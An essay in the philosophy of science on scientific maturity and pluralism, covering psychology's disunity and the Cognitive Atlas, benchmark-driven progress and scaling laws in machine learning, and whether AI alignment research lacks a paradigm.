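Toulmin thought that researchers in a mature discipline share their aims, and Masterman expected that a field with too many paradigms would mature when a deeper one absorbed the others. Many people go further and treat disunity as the mark of an immature science. Hibbert calls this the received view. It usually rests on a reading of Kuhn, and she argues that it gives psychologists the wrong advice.

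### Immaturity as disunity

On the standard view, a science is immature if its researchers work in many unconnected frameworks. Hibbert uses "framework" loosely to mean a group's concepts, theories, goals, methods and idea of a good explanation. The group can be a whole discipline or a single research group.

Staats held the plainest form of the view that a mature science must be unified. He thought that every science begins in disunity, and he wrote in 2004 that psychologists had produced a "plethora" of unrelated results but had put little effort into unifying them. He thought this was why Toulmin had called psychology a would-be science. Rand and Ilardi wanted a "consilient" psychology, one whose findings fit together and also fit those of neighbouring sciences.

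In 2004, the psychologist Gregg Henriques asked whether psychology is a single science that is not yet unified or a "heterogeneous federation" that will break up into many smaller fields. A break-up would not necessarily be a failure. Researchers who study the senses could keep using Weber's law in their own departments, and their science might look more mature once nobody compared it with the study of personality.

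These writers do not distinguish the complaint that psychology has too many frameworks from the complaint that its frameworks do not connect. A field can have many frameworks that do connect. In medicine, a cardiologist explains a heart attack by a blocked artery and an epidemiologist explains it by smoking, but both know that smoking damages arteries, which links the two explanations.

### Reasons for keeping several frameworks

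The philosophers Stephen Kellert, Helen Longino and C. Kenneth Waters distinguish pluralism from "plurality", the mere fact that a field has several frameworks. They defend a cautious pluralism, in which researchers can learn whether a part of the world needs several accounts only by studying it. Hull quotes this thesis in *Scientific Pluralism*, a review of the book they edited in 2006. For example, physicists might need one account of their subject and psychologists five, and no philosopher could work this out beforehand.

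An older ideal of unity was reduction, deriving social theories from psychology, psychology from biology, and so on down to physics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Pluralism* (2021) describes Jerry Fodor's 1974 objection that a generalisation in economics can cover events that have nothing physical in common. For example, people pay debts with coins, cheques and bank transfers, and an economist can generalise about these payments although no law of physics groups them together. But Fodor's objection leaves other kinds of unity open. Otto Neurath, an organiser of the unity of science movement, wanted scientists to be able to combine their laws for practical purposes. He said that controlling a forest fire requires connecting laws from chemistry, biology and sociology.

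Nancy Cartwright thinks the world is "dappled", orderly in some places and unruly in others. Newton's laws work very well for a weight bobbing on a spring in a laboratory, but she thinks it is an article of faith that they apply to every system outside the laboratory. If she is right about physics, there may be no laws covering all behaviour for psychologists to find either. But researchers who have failed to explain something can't easily tell whether it is unruly or they just need a better theory.

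Sandra Mitchell distinguishes two kinds of pluralism. Under *competitive* pluralism, a field keeps several lines of research open until it can identify the right one. Staats could accept this, because it ends in unity. Under *compatible* pluralism, the alternatives may be permanent because they describe different parts or levels of a complex system. For example, a social epidemiologist might attribute the shorter lives of poor people to working conditions, and a molecular epidemiologist might attribute them to changes in cells. Mitchell expects scientists to integrate explanations like these. Rand and Ilardi would then have much less to object to, even though the field would still have several frameworks.

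Hasok Chang gives a more practical reason. He thinks a field gains by tolerating several systems of practice, since each may produce something the others cannot, and gains again when they interact. In *Feyerabend and Kuhn on Monism and Pluralism*, Chang (2024) discusses Feyerabend's example of Brownian motion, the constant jiggling of tiny particles suspended in water. Feyerabend argued that people working only with the thermodynamics of the time, which described heat without mentioning molecules, would not have discovered that this motion was a problem for their theory. The rival kinetic theory, which explains heat by the motion of molecules, gave predictions that experimenters could test. Chang allows that the history could be disputed but finds the general point plausible.

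Hull doubted that there are enough serious rivals for this to happen often. He noted that biologists have proposed more than twenty explanations for sexual reproduction, but that a contributor to the 2006 book who found that number impressive had investigated only three. He also thought that science would slow appreciably if philosophers persuaded scientists to become pluralists. He suggested "a bit of monism" for areas that already have plenty of respectable theories, and psychology seems to be one of them.

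*Reassessing Kuhn's Theoretical Monism* likewise argues that Chang and other pluralists overcorrect for Kuhn's view that specialists work efficiently because they share one theory. Chang can accept much of this, since he allows a research tradition to keep to one framework as long as it interacts with traditions that use others. So the two sides mostly disagree about how large a group can share one framework before the group starts to miss things.

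Hibbert uses the pluralist arguments only to show that pluralism might be right for psychology. If it is, then on the received view that a mature science must be unified, psychology can mature only if psychologists give up diversity they ought to keep. She therefore looks for a criterion of maturity that does not involve unity.

### How a consideration becomes a reason

Her criterion comes from the philosopher Dudley Shapere, who asked in the 1980s how scientists come to treat some considerations as reasons and others as irrelevant. A consideration can be a theory, a method, a goal or a standard for what counts as an observation. It is *internal* to a science when researchers have relied on it successfully, have no specific grounds for doubting it, and find it relevant to their subject. Otherwise it is *external*. (Metaxopoulos used the same words differently, to contrast evidence and argument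 with religion or politics.) Nobody can tell in advance which considerations will be internal, because that depends on what turns out to work, and later failures can make an internal consideration external again.

A young science has few considerations of its own to guide research, so its researchers have to take ideas from almost anywhere. Shapere gives the example of seventeenth-century scientists who adopted atomism partly because they disliked Aristotle's philosophy, rather than because of anything they had found in nature. As a science matures, researchers increasingly draw on its own results to decide which problems to study and how. Hibbert defines maturity by this change. Her criterion resembles Lakatos's positive heuristic, but it covers methods and standards as well as theories, and it does not require anyone to have had a plan.

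A mature science can still take its topics from outside the field. An epidemic may lead a government to pay for research on a virus, and virology does not become less mature when virologists accept the money. It would become less mature only if they let something without a record of success, such as the government's wishes, decide which answers they accept.

Shapere's account of theology in astronomy shows how a consideration can become external to a science. Newton believed that God occasionally had to intervene in the planets' motions. He also objected to Descartes's physics on theological grounds, while Leibniz and his followers thought Newton's own views atheistic. Shapere did not think any of them was bringing something foreign into science, because they had too few well-tested considerations to do without theology. Astronomers gradually found that they could explain the planets' motions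 by physical laws alone. In the 1780s, for example, Pierre-Simon Laplace showed that a worrying drift in the motions of Jupiter and Saturn was part of a cycle of about nine hundred years caused by gravitation. Nobody had refuted the belief that God intervenes, but astronomers no longer needed it, and it had never helped them predict where a planet would be.

Scientists did not always expect theories of different subjects to fit together. Then physicists found one theory for falling bodies and planets, and connected electricity with magnetism and with light. Others connected the structure of atoms with the lines in their spectra and with valency, the number of bonds an atom can form. After enough of these successes, scientists could fault a new theory for not fitting the kind of theory that had worked elsewhere.

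### Unification as an imported standard

Shapere thought that unification had proved successful for science as a whole. Hibbert thinks that it has proved successful only in physics and chemistry, and that psychologists who demand unity are borrowing a standard from those sciences. They have used it for a long time without comparable results. She suggests that they stop requiring unity, so that they are free to find out whether pluralism works better for them.

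Unification has had some success in psychology, as Hibbert admits. Researchers can identify some mental states from brain scans with a degree of accuracy, and comparing the mind to a computer has given psychologists and neuroscientists a shared way of thinking about it. She replies that many psychologists still worry about disunity, so this success is not enough by their own standards. This argument is weak because their worry shows that they want more unity, and they may want it because the unity they have achieved has been useful.

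A standard also has to be adopted before it has a track record. Physicists could not cite the unification of electricity and magnetism as a precedent until they had achieved it. Shapere expected any young science to borrow standards, as psychologists do with unification, and they would be wrong only if they kept insisting on it after it had clearly failed. Hibbert accepts that unification may yet succeed in psychology. Pluralism has no track record there either, so her account supports trying both more than it supports choosing pluralism.

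Hibbert also leaves it unclear when a standard's success in one science is a good reason for another science to adopt it. If chemists were right to adopt a standard that had first succeeded in mechanics, then it sometimes is, but she gives no rule for deciding when two sciences are similar enough.

### The Cognitive Atlas

Hibbert's main example is the Cognitive Atlas, an online reference work on mental processes that Russell Poldrack and colleagues began developing in 2008 to help researchers combine the results of brain studies. By February 2011, 2,613 published papers mentioned working memory together with brain scans, recordings of the brain's electrical activity or studies of brain damage. The papers were not all about the same process, because "working memory" has three definitions, and each goes with its own kind of experiment.

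| Meaning of "working memory" | Typical experiment |
|---|---|
| Holding information in mind | A monkey sees a light, waits, and then looks at the place where it appeared |
| Manipulating information held in mind | A person hears jumbled letters and numbers and repeats them in order |
| Remembering the parts of a task that change over time | A rat searches a maze in which the location of the food varies |

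Some researchers call the first process "short-term memory" instead. A search for "working memory" will therefore miss some papers about that process and turn up others about something else.

Researchers also confuse tasks with the processes they are supposed to measure. In the Sternberg task, people memorise a short list and then say whether a new item was on it. Researchers often call this the "Sternberg working memory task", as if the task as a whole measured working memory. But a task measures a process only through a comparison between conditions. The difference in performance between long and short lists may reflect working memory, while the difference between items that were on the list and items that weren't may reflect another process.

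The Atlas has separate entries for concepts and tasks, and contributors link them by asserting that a particular comparison measures a particular process. They can debate a definition on the entry's page. If they cannot agree, the entry can "fork" into several, with a page that directs readers to each meaning. Poldrack's team illustrated this with working memory, which would have one entry for each of the three definitions.

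Hibbert points out that forking could serve two purposes. Poldrack's team seem to regard it as a step towards a vocabulary that everyone accepts, but the Atlas could also keep the disagreements permanently and help researchers translate results between frameworks. The project's website partly supports her reading, since it lists the ability to record disagreement as a fundamental feature. In 2016, she thought it was too early to tell whether this would succeed.

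The Cognitive Atlas has since grown from 904 terms in 2011 to the 1,744 that *Automated, Efficient, and Accelerated Knowledge Modeling of the Cognitive Neuroimaging Literature* counted in 2019. Yet its entry for working memory has one definition instead of three, and that definition combines maintaining information with updating it. Another page presents a theory that divides working memory into active maintenance, updating, limited capacity and the resolution of interference. The theory is based on *Working Memory*, the proceedings of a workshop held by the US National Institute of Mental Health.

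The page lists the same measure for the last three of these. It comes from the n-back task, in which people watch a series of items and say whether each one matches the item n places earlier. The measure is the difference between their results when n is 3 and when n is 1. If one comparison measures three things, researchers who find a change in it can't tell which of the three changed.

The confusion continues outside the Atlas. *Apples and oranges* reported in 2025 that studies with the same label still make different comparisons, and that studies making the same comparison have different labels. But researchers broadly agree on the core features of working memory, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, even though they disagree about how to explain them.

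Growth is a poor measure of success for a reference work of this kind. *Interdisciplinary perspectives on the development, integration, and application of cognitive ontologies* (Hastings, Frishkoff and colleagues, 2014) proposed a harder test: whether researchers across the field adopt the definitions and can draw valid inferences with them. Researchers could apply this test to the three meanings of working memory by sorting published brain studies by the meaning each one used. If the sorted studies predicted brain activity in new experiments better than studies grouped under a single label, that result would begin to build the kind of record that Hibbert requires.

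Researchers also have a practical reason not to divide their terms too finely. *Atlases of cognition with large-scale human brain mapping* explains that people who pool brain scans need each term to apply to several studies so that they can tell whether a finding holds beyond one experiment.

### Judging success before there are standards

The test just described assumes that a good concept of working memory should help predict brain activity. Some psychologists would reject that, because they want to explain behaviour and do not mind if their concepts match nothing in particular in the brain. Hibbert recognises the difficulty. Cognitive neuroscientists have not settled whether a good explanation should use everyday mental categories, the refined versions that psychologists use, or new ones drawn from brain scans. As *Language and/or memory* observes, they must assume some list of mental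 capacities before they start their experiments.

The account looks circular because a standard becomes internal by leading to success, but researchers need standards to recognise success. Hibbert says success means something like accurate predictions, good explanations and useful applications, and that each science must work out in practice what counts as accurate, good or useful.

This is not a serious problem if people can recognise a success without using the disputed standard. People could tell boiling water from ice before they had thermometers, and Pasteur's farmers could count their surviving sheep without a theory of immunity. If a theory of memory led to a much better way of teaching children to read, psychologists from rival schools would probably all call it a success.

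Explanations are harder to judge this way. One group may explain a man's temper by his unconscious wishes and another by what his parents rewarded, and each may think the other has explained nothing. If a field offers only explanations, Hibbert's criterion can't show which of its considerations have become internal, because its members have no agreed success, like boiling water, to trace back to those considerations.

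### Criticising a self-satisfied field

If each framework has its own standards of success, a group could adopt standards that it always meets. Hibbert replies that her position is realist. The world does not depend on what anyone thinks, and it limits which theories and practices will lead to successful predictions, explanations and applications. A framework therefore cannot succeed merely by being coherent. She adds that her account excludes pseudosciences, because their practitioners do not respond properly to their failure to build a record of success.

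The reply works against people who make predictions. Astrologers could not make their forecasts come true by making their theory more coherent. But the reply fails against Watkins's theologian, because no event could show him that he was wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar worry that religious thinking might qualify as one of Ian Hacking's "styles of scientific reasoning", each of which defines its own standard of validity.

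Hibbert also concedes more than she admits in her remark about pseudoscience. Somebody has to decide what a proper response to failure is, and the supporters of a pseudoscience will think their own responses are proper. She needs at least one rule that applies to a field whether or not its members have learned to follow it, such as a rule that they should make claims that could fail and keep track of the ones that do. Shapere denied that anyone could judge science from outside in this way, but even Feyerabend, in letters to Kuhn that Chang quotes, wanted all scientists to keep their theories testable and avoid ad hoc hypotheses.

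Standards that psychologists take from physics therefore differ in whether they depend on what minds are like. Whether psychologists should seek unity does depend on this, and the history of electricity is weak evidence about minds. Meehl also used physics as a model, but his main objection to psychologists' statistical tests was arithmetical. It holds whatever minds are like, so psychologists can't dismiss it as applying only to physics.

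Longino's rules for criticism can be used to examine a self-satisfied group without prescribing its beliefs. She thinks a scientific community should have forums for criticism, take up the criticism it receives, judge by publicly recognised standards, and treat different groups as equal in authority. A school that sends its papers only to its own members for review would break these rules, even if it considered itself successful. But the rules can protect people who object in bad faith, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives climate scepticism as an example of dissent that can harm a science.

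A group's rivals may be its most useful critics because, if Feyerabend was right about Brownian motion, they can find failures that the group would never find in its own research. This is a stronger argument for pluralism than Hibbert's because it does not depend on psychology being different from physics. But rivals can find these failures only if they understand one another's results. Two laboratories that use "working memory" for different processes cannot refute each other, so Rand and Ilardi were right to worry about missing connections even if psychology never needs a single framework.

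## Machine learning: rapid progress without an accepted theory

Rival groups can correct one another only if they can compare results. In machine learning, where programs learn patterns from data instead of following rules written by a person, researchers do this without an agreed theory by holding contests on shared data. The field has produced systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and won its makers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Yet researchers still can't say in general why their methods work so well.

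### Rival camps in early AI

People applied Kuhn's vocabulary to artificial intelligence long before the present boom. In an essay in their 1990 sourcebook on the foundations of AI, Derek Partridge and Yorick Wilks described a Kuhnian crisis over method. Software engineers were supposed to write a complete specification and then show that the program met it, but Partridge and Wilks thought nobody could specify in advance what counts as handling ordinary language correctly. AI researchers instead had to run a program, study its mistakes and revise it, and Partridge and Wilks wanted them to turn this habit into a proper discipline.

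Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, call the AI of the 1950s to the 1980s a protoscience. They draw on archives, publication records and 45 interviews with researchers, officials and executives. The field's founders disagreed about what intelligence was. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon imitated the way people solve problems, John McCarthy relied on formal logic, and Marvin Minsky expected intelligence to emerge from many simple parts working together. Frank Rosenblatt built networks of artificial neurons. McCarthy later regretted that they had "separate empires" and seldom talked.

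Each camp had model solutions, but only to toy problems, such as moving imaginary blocks, because computers were too weak for anything larger. Success on a small problem was poor evidence that a method would work on a larger one, since the number of possibilities grows exponentially with the size of the problem. The field resembled Masterman's multiple-paradigm science, except that its problems were too easy to show which camp was on the right track.

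The field's main funder, the US defence research agency DARPA, did little to force a comparison. J. C. R. Licklider, who directed its computing programmes from 1962 to 1964, believed in funding "people, not projects". According to a history DARPA commissioned, programme managers often lacked the expertise to judge the work, so they watched how nervous the speakers were and how the other grant holders reacted. The grant holders avoided embarrassing one another in front of the manager. The market for expert systems, which reason from hand-entered rules, collapsed in the late 1980s, and much of the money disappeared.

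### Contests instead of arguments

In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA manager, had a small budget for speech recognition and wanted to see what it achieved. He proposed a contest in which programs would transcribe previously unseen recordings. The team whose program transcribed the most words correctly would win the grant, and every team would have to share its methods.

His colleague Charles Wayne ran the first contest in 1987. Carnegie Mellon University entered a system based on rules about language, and the company BBN entered a hidden Markov model, which uses examples to estimate how probable each sequence of words is. Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering", but BBN's won narrowly. The next year, with five more teams taking part, it beat the rule-based system decisively. Unlike most clients of the advisers Ravetz described, DARPA could now recognise a failure and wanted to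 know about it.

Koch and Peterson use this episode to contrast two ways of judging research:

| | Organic evaluation | Formal evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Many researchers, each choosing whether to build on a result | A central body that sets the test |
| What counts | Several values, such as novelty, simplicity and explanation | One value or very few, such as accuracy |
| How the verdict arrives | Slowly, as techniques spread from group to group | At once, from standard data and scoring |

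Most sciences use both informal and formal evaluation. A biologist's theory of how a bacterium behaves may take years to gain acceptance among other biologists, while a drug based on it is tested in a clinical trial with an outcome measure chosen in advance. Koch and Peterson think AI is unusual because formal evaluation took over the whole field, including work that would count as basic research elsewhere.

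A benchmark produces agreement by narrowing the question. Suppose one researcher thinks that understanding speech requires grammar and another thinks it requires only statistics. They could argue for years, but if both accept the same 1,000 recordings as a fair test, and one's program gets 82 per cent of the words right and the other's 74, they have to agree about which did better. The loser can then copy the winner's method without adopting the winner's beliefs about language. Kuhn's electricians did something similar while disputing Symmer's two-fluid theory, though they shared most of Franklin's theory.

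For about 25 years, researchers kept working in different ways despite these contests. Several families of methods, including decision trees, support vector machines and neural networks, were popular at different times. Researchers also had some theory, such as Vladimir Vapnik's, which linked a method's ability to handle new cases to its simplicity. Papers often plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, so a method that needed little data could earn credit even if it did not come first.

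### How deep learning took over

That changed after the 2012 contest on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled pictures. A neural network called AlexNet beat every rival by more than 10 percentage points. Its design was almost the same as that of a network Yann LeCun had built in 1989. The main difference was that AlexNet had 60 million adjustable numbers, or parameters, while LeCun's network had about 10,000. Its makers trained it on graphics chips designed for video games. Large networks with many layers, an approach known as deep learning, soon dominated other contests too.

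Koch and Peterson checked this story against 90,000 papers published in 14 leading venues between 1993 and 2018. They used keywords to estimate how fast new papers appeared on each of five approaches. The rate for deep learning rose sharply in 2013, while the rates for the other approaches stayed roughly level, so their share of the fast-growing field shrank. Koch and Peterson call the result a "monoculture", with one approach, one measure of success and a few powerful companies.

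The publication counts are much stronger evidence that research became concentrated than of why it did. Graphics chips, huge datasets and money from technology companies all arrived at about the same time, and researchers may have left other methods because those methods worked less well. The interviews provide a little evidence about the cause. A scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that adding data and computing power guaranteed some improvement, whereas nobody could predict an intellectual breakthrough. If careers depend on beating the best score, researchers have a good reason to build a larger version of the best existing model.

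The 2024 version mostly presents benchmarks as the conditions that allowed deep learning to develop. Their later revision, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, describes a "symbiosis" in which deep learning also reinforced the reliance on benchmarks. Large networks were exceptionally good at the one thing that benchmarks measured, and because nobody could see how the networks worked, reviewers found it harder to judge them by anything else. The revision's account is better because it explains why benchmarks coexisted with many methods for decades and the field narrowed only when an opaque method started outperforming the others.

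### What a score can hide

A benchmark score is a measurement, so it raises the same question of construct validity as a psychological test. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) describes several ways a high score can mislead.

The first is contamination. Developers train large models on so much text that the test questions may be in it. Suppose a model could answer 70 per cent of the questions on a 1,000-question test without having seen them, but has memorised the answers to 200. It will get those 200 right and 70 per cent of the other 800, for a score of 76 per cent. It will then rank above a better model that scores 74 per cent without having memorised any answers.

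A model can also learn a shortcut. Image classifiers are much better at recognising cows on grass than on a beach, presumably because most of the cows in their training pictures stood on grass. Testing them on similar pictures will not reveal the problem, just as repeating a psychological study with the same faulty measure will not reveal the fault.

Rankings can depend on which tasks the organisers choose. Nguyen, following earlier researchers, calls this the "benchmark lottery". Suppose model A scores 90, 60 and 70 on three tasks and model B scores 80, 75 and 68. B has the higher average, by 74.3 to 73.3, but without the second task A leads by 80 to 74.

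The computer scientist Moritz Hardt is more optimistic. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* he argues that model rankings are more trustworthy than scores. A 2019 study of ImageNet supports this. Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new test pictures, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models that had done best on the old pictures mostly did best on the new ones.

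Hardt and the critics of the benchmark lottery can both be right, because Recht's group tested models on new pictures but kept the task the same. Researchers have good grounds for saying that one model classifies ImageNet-style pictures better than another, but much weaker grounds for saying it is the better model in general, which is usually what people want to know.

The position paper *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026) reports two further problems. The first is that some companies test models privately before putting one on a public leaderboard. If a company tries ten equally good versions and chance alone moves each score by about a point, the highest-scoring one will look about 1.5 points better than it is. The second is that a benchmark can no longer rank the leading models once they all score near the maximum. A study of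 sixty benchmarks for language models found that this is now normal. Researchers usually respond by making a harder test.

Their main complaint is about how the field treats ideas that score badly at first. They borrow the biological term *exaptation*, which describes a trait that evolved for one use and later serves another, the way some jaw bones of early mammals became parts of the ear. An idea can be reused like this only if somebody keeps working on it in the meantime. Neural networks looked worse than support vector machines around 2000, and researchers had tried neural translation by 1997, long before it outperformed statistical translation.

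These examples are weaker than they look. Computers in 1997 could not have trained a modern translation network, no matter how researchers judged the idea, and neural networks returned to favor by winning a contest. Lotfi and colleagues concede that neural translation eventually did well enough on benchmarks to prove its worth. Their cases are better evidence for Laudan's distinction between accepting a theory and pursuing it. Benchmark scores help people decide which method to use today, but they are a poor guide to which method deserves another ten years of work.

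### The charge of alchemy

In 2017 Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht accepted an award at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, for a paper they had presented there ten years earlier. They recalled that colleagues in 2007 had insisted on mathematical guarantees, and compared the new work on deep learning to alchemy. Yann LeCun strongly disagreed, replying that abandoning effective methods because no theory yet explains them is like looking for lost keys under a street light when you dropped them somewhere else.

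LeCun turned out to be right on the practical question, because researchers who kept using methods they did not understand got extraordinary results. But Rahimi and Recht had not said that deep learning failed. Van Helmont, too, weighed his willow soundly but had no way of knowing that he should look to the air. Other researchers came to accept the description. In a 2020 paper on the design of language models, Noam Shazeer did not explain why his designs worked and credited "divine benevolence". François Chollet told Koch and Peterson that he and his colleagues were doing engineering, not science.

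Nguyen asks why people call deep learning alchemy when medicine and neuroscience also work with incomplete theories. His first answer is that scientists in other fields can usually tell at what level to look for an explanation, such as the molecule or the cell, while a neural network's odd behavior might come from single neurons, the training data or the way training proceeded. His second answer is that networks represent their inputs as long lists of numbers with no obvious meaning, whereas a chemist's molecules have formulas. The second contrast is more convincing than the first, which overstates the agreement in neuroscience, where researchers still argue about whether everyday mental categories are the right level for describing the brain.

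### Three kinds of rigour

Nguyen replaces the single charge with questions about three kinds of rigour. *Conceptual rigour* is clarity about basic terms. *Epistemic rigour* is the ability to establish knowledge, which requires results that others can reproduce, predict and explain. *Operational rigour* is the ability to build systems that perform reliably.

He thinks deep learning is weakest on the first two and that operational rigour has replaced them. Aircraft engineers test a wing to confirm what aerodynamics already implies, whereas developers test a language model because often no theory predicts what it will do. Developers can train a model directly to improve its score, which is impossible with a patient or a planet, so deep learning can progress this way.

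Conceptual rigour is low partly because researchers mean different things by "intelligence". Some emphasise what a system can do and others how efficiently it learns, so they can disagree about whether the same model is intelligent. Nguyen denies that any definition of intelligence serves as a hard core in Lakatos's sense. The benchmark contests made this disagreement tolerable, since people could work on transcribing speech without deciding what intelligence was.

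Nguyen also credits the early rule-based systems with strong epistemic rigour, because anyone could trace how they reached an answer. Koch and Peterson call the same period a protoscience. The two descriptions are compatible because understanding each program did not help the camps decide whose approach would work on harder problems. A field can therefore be immature even when all its systems are transparent.

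Kuhn's four conditions for maturity also give a mixed result. Machine learning produces concrete predictions and consistent successes, and improving its techniques is hard. It has trouble with the third condition, which requires a theory that justifies the techniques, explains their limits and suggests how to improve them. Some of its successful predictions are also about other subjects. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins very well, but a science of machine learning would have to predict what networks themselves will do.

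### A mechanics of learning

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, think a science of deep learning has begun. They admit that understanding is still "primitive" and that theory has little influence on daily practice. But they point out that researchers can record every number in a network at every step of training, so the obstacle is complexity. They propose to handle it as physicists do with a gas, by predicting overall quantities such as pressure without following each molecule. They call this project *learning mechanics*.

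They offer five lines of evidence. Researchers can solve some simplified networks exactly, and these learn the strongest patterns in the data first, as real networks often do. Researchers can also work out what happens as a network becomes infinitely wide. They have found simple laws that hold in large networks, and rules for adjusting training settings. And very different networks often develop similar internal representations.

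One of the laws shows what a successful piece of this theory looks like. Training reduces a network's *loss*, a measure of its error, by changing the parameters in small steps. Near the bottom of a valley in the loss, if x is the distance from the lowest point, λ is the curvature of the valley and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps, then each step changes x to

(1 − ηλ)x.

With a learning rate of 0.01 and a curvature of 150, the factor is −0.5, so each step crosses the valley and halves the distance to the bottom. With a curvature of 250, the factor is −1.5, and each step is larger than the last. The dividing line is a curvature of 2/η, here 200. When researchers train ordinary networks on all their data at once, the curvature typically rises to about 2/η and hovers there, although the simple formula suggests that training should then go out of control. In 2022, Damian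 and colleagues explained that the growing swings push the network towards flatter parts of the landscape, which shrinks the swings again.

This is a precise prediction and a real explanation, though developers train large models on small batches of data, where the behaviour is more complicated. It also describes how training proceeds rather than what the network learns.

Learning mechanics does well on Lakatos's requirement of a plan, and few disputed fields have put so much in writing beforehand. Simon and colleagues begin with simplified networks that are linear or infinitely wide, much as Newton began by treating planets as points. They name the simplifications they want to remove and list ten open problems. They also say that their working assumption, that real networks roughly approximate infinite ones, would be false if being finite brought some general benefit that nobody could get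 in another way.

Nguyen accepts that a theory of the learning process may be emerging, and he disagrees with Simon's group mainly about how far it could go. He suspects that some of what networks do may have no description short enough for a person to understand. Even so, Simon and colleagues could still be right about the overall quantities, just as an excellent theory of gases can be no help in predicting where one molecule will go. But people who rely on AI often want to know about a single case, such as whether a model will invent a source in a legal brief.

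### Scaling laws

The regularity with the greatest practical use is the *scaling law*. Within one family of networks, the loss falls in a predictable way as developers increase computing power, data or the size of the network. For computing power C, the simplest form is

L = aC^(−b),

where a and b are numbers that researchers get by fitting small training runs.

Suppose the smallest run has a loss of 3.00, a run with 10 times the computing power has 2.67, and one with 100 times has 2.38. These losses fit the formula with a = 3 and b = 0.05, so every tenfold increase cuts the loss by about 11 per cent. With 10,000 times the computing power, the loss should be 3 × 10,000^(−0.05), or 1.89, and a company can make this forecast before it pays for the run.

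The forecast depends on the form of the law. No model can predict text perfectly, so some versions add a constant for the loss that will always remain. The formula L = 1 + 2C^(−0.08) gives almost the same losses as before for the three small runs (3.00, 2.66 and 2.38), but a different forecast for the large one (1.96). Only a larger run could show which formula is better.

These are novel predictions by Lakatos's standard, and Nguyen notes that the laws have held over many orders of magnitude. But nobody can reliably derive b from the data and the design of the network. Researchers have to measure it again for each new family, much as the astronomer could correct Kepler's rule for Jupiter only by observing Jupiter. Simon and colleagues similarly note that Kepler, Boyle and Ohm all found their laws before anyone could explain them.

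### The sudden drop in 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI released figures that appear to challenge the law. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the pretraining losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 (2022). Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses these losses for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The data cover 13 models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

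If computing power had grown at a steady rate, the formula would predict a slight slowdown. Chollet had also told Koch and Peterson that scaling had been giving diminishing returns for years. Instead, the losses fell faster over time.

But a scaling law relates loss to computing power, and Cotra and colleagues plotted it against the date. If a company multiplies its computing power by r each year, the formula implies that the loss falls each year by roughly

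b × L × ln r.

If a and b are the same and the loss has not changed much, a fall 7.1 times as fast requires ln r to be 7.1 times as large. Whether that is believable depends on the starting value of r. If OpenAI had been multiplying its computing power by 4 each year, it would have had to start multiplying it by nearly 19,000, which is absurd. If it had been multiplying it by only 1.3, it would have had to increase that factor to only about 6.4.

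There is some reason to think that it had stalled. The pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, using computing power it already had. The evidence is mostly public remarks and outside estimates, but this account helps explain the sharp bend, because it implies that the slow period before it was abnormal too.

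Better methods would also bend the line, by changing a or b. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured how much methods had improved between 2019 and 2025 by training small models with each year's public datasets and designs. Better data improved results as much as a 12-fold increase in computing power would have, and better designs as much as a 3.7-fold increase. They compared benchmark scores because the training data differed, and their models were much smaller than OpenAI's. Still, OpenAI's methods probably improved too. Later models may also have been trained on more code, which would especially lower their loss on the test sample of code.

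The drop does not refute the scaling law, which applies within one family of models and does not predict when a company will change its methods or buy more chips. The drop does not prove that methods changed either, though they probably did. To separate the effect of new methods from that of more computing power, OpenAI would have to disclose the computing power used to train each model and the curve it had fitted to smaller models of the same kind. A large model whose results were far from its own family's curve would be evidence against the law.

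Jared Kaplan, the lead author of a well-known 2020 paper on scaling laws and now chief scientist at Anthropic, responded by publishing the losses of his company's models as well. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss does not measure the effects of the next stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. Two systems with the same pretraining loss could therefore differ greatly in ability, and the scaling law for that loss would not show which was more capable.

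## Whether AI alignment lacks a paradigm

Machine learning researchers can agree on which method won a contest without agreeing on why. Alignment researchers seldom have a contest to settle their main question, which is whether an AI system will pursue the aims people intend in situations nobody has tested. Many of them call their field pre-paradigmatic. Kuhn himself gave up the phrase "pre-paradigm period", but alignment researchers still find the term useful and use it in several senses.

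### Four complaints under one word

Dovetail, a group that works on agent foundations (the mathematical study of what goal-directed systems are), uses "pre-paradigmatic" in its most familiar sense, to mean lacking a generally agreed set of concepts, theories and methods. Its page *Pre-paradigmatic* adds that researchers do agree on a cluster of problems, and that many of Dovetail's projects therefore try to find definitions.

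Others doubt that the field agrees even on the problem. "Make AI systems behave well" leaves open what the systems will be like and what counts as behaving well. Someone who expects future systems to resemble today's language models will experiment on those, while someone who expects near-perfect planners may study decision theory. Each could succeed without making progress on the other's problem. *Disagreements about Alignment* warns that researchers might align an AI only "within some framework" and hope for the best. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) separates three aims that people pursue under the same name: task reliability, social judiciousness and takeover avoidance. These aims could conflict, since a model that questions a doubtful instruction may be more judicious but less reliable.

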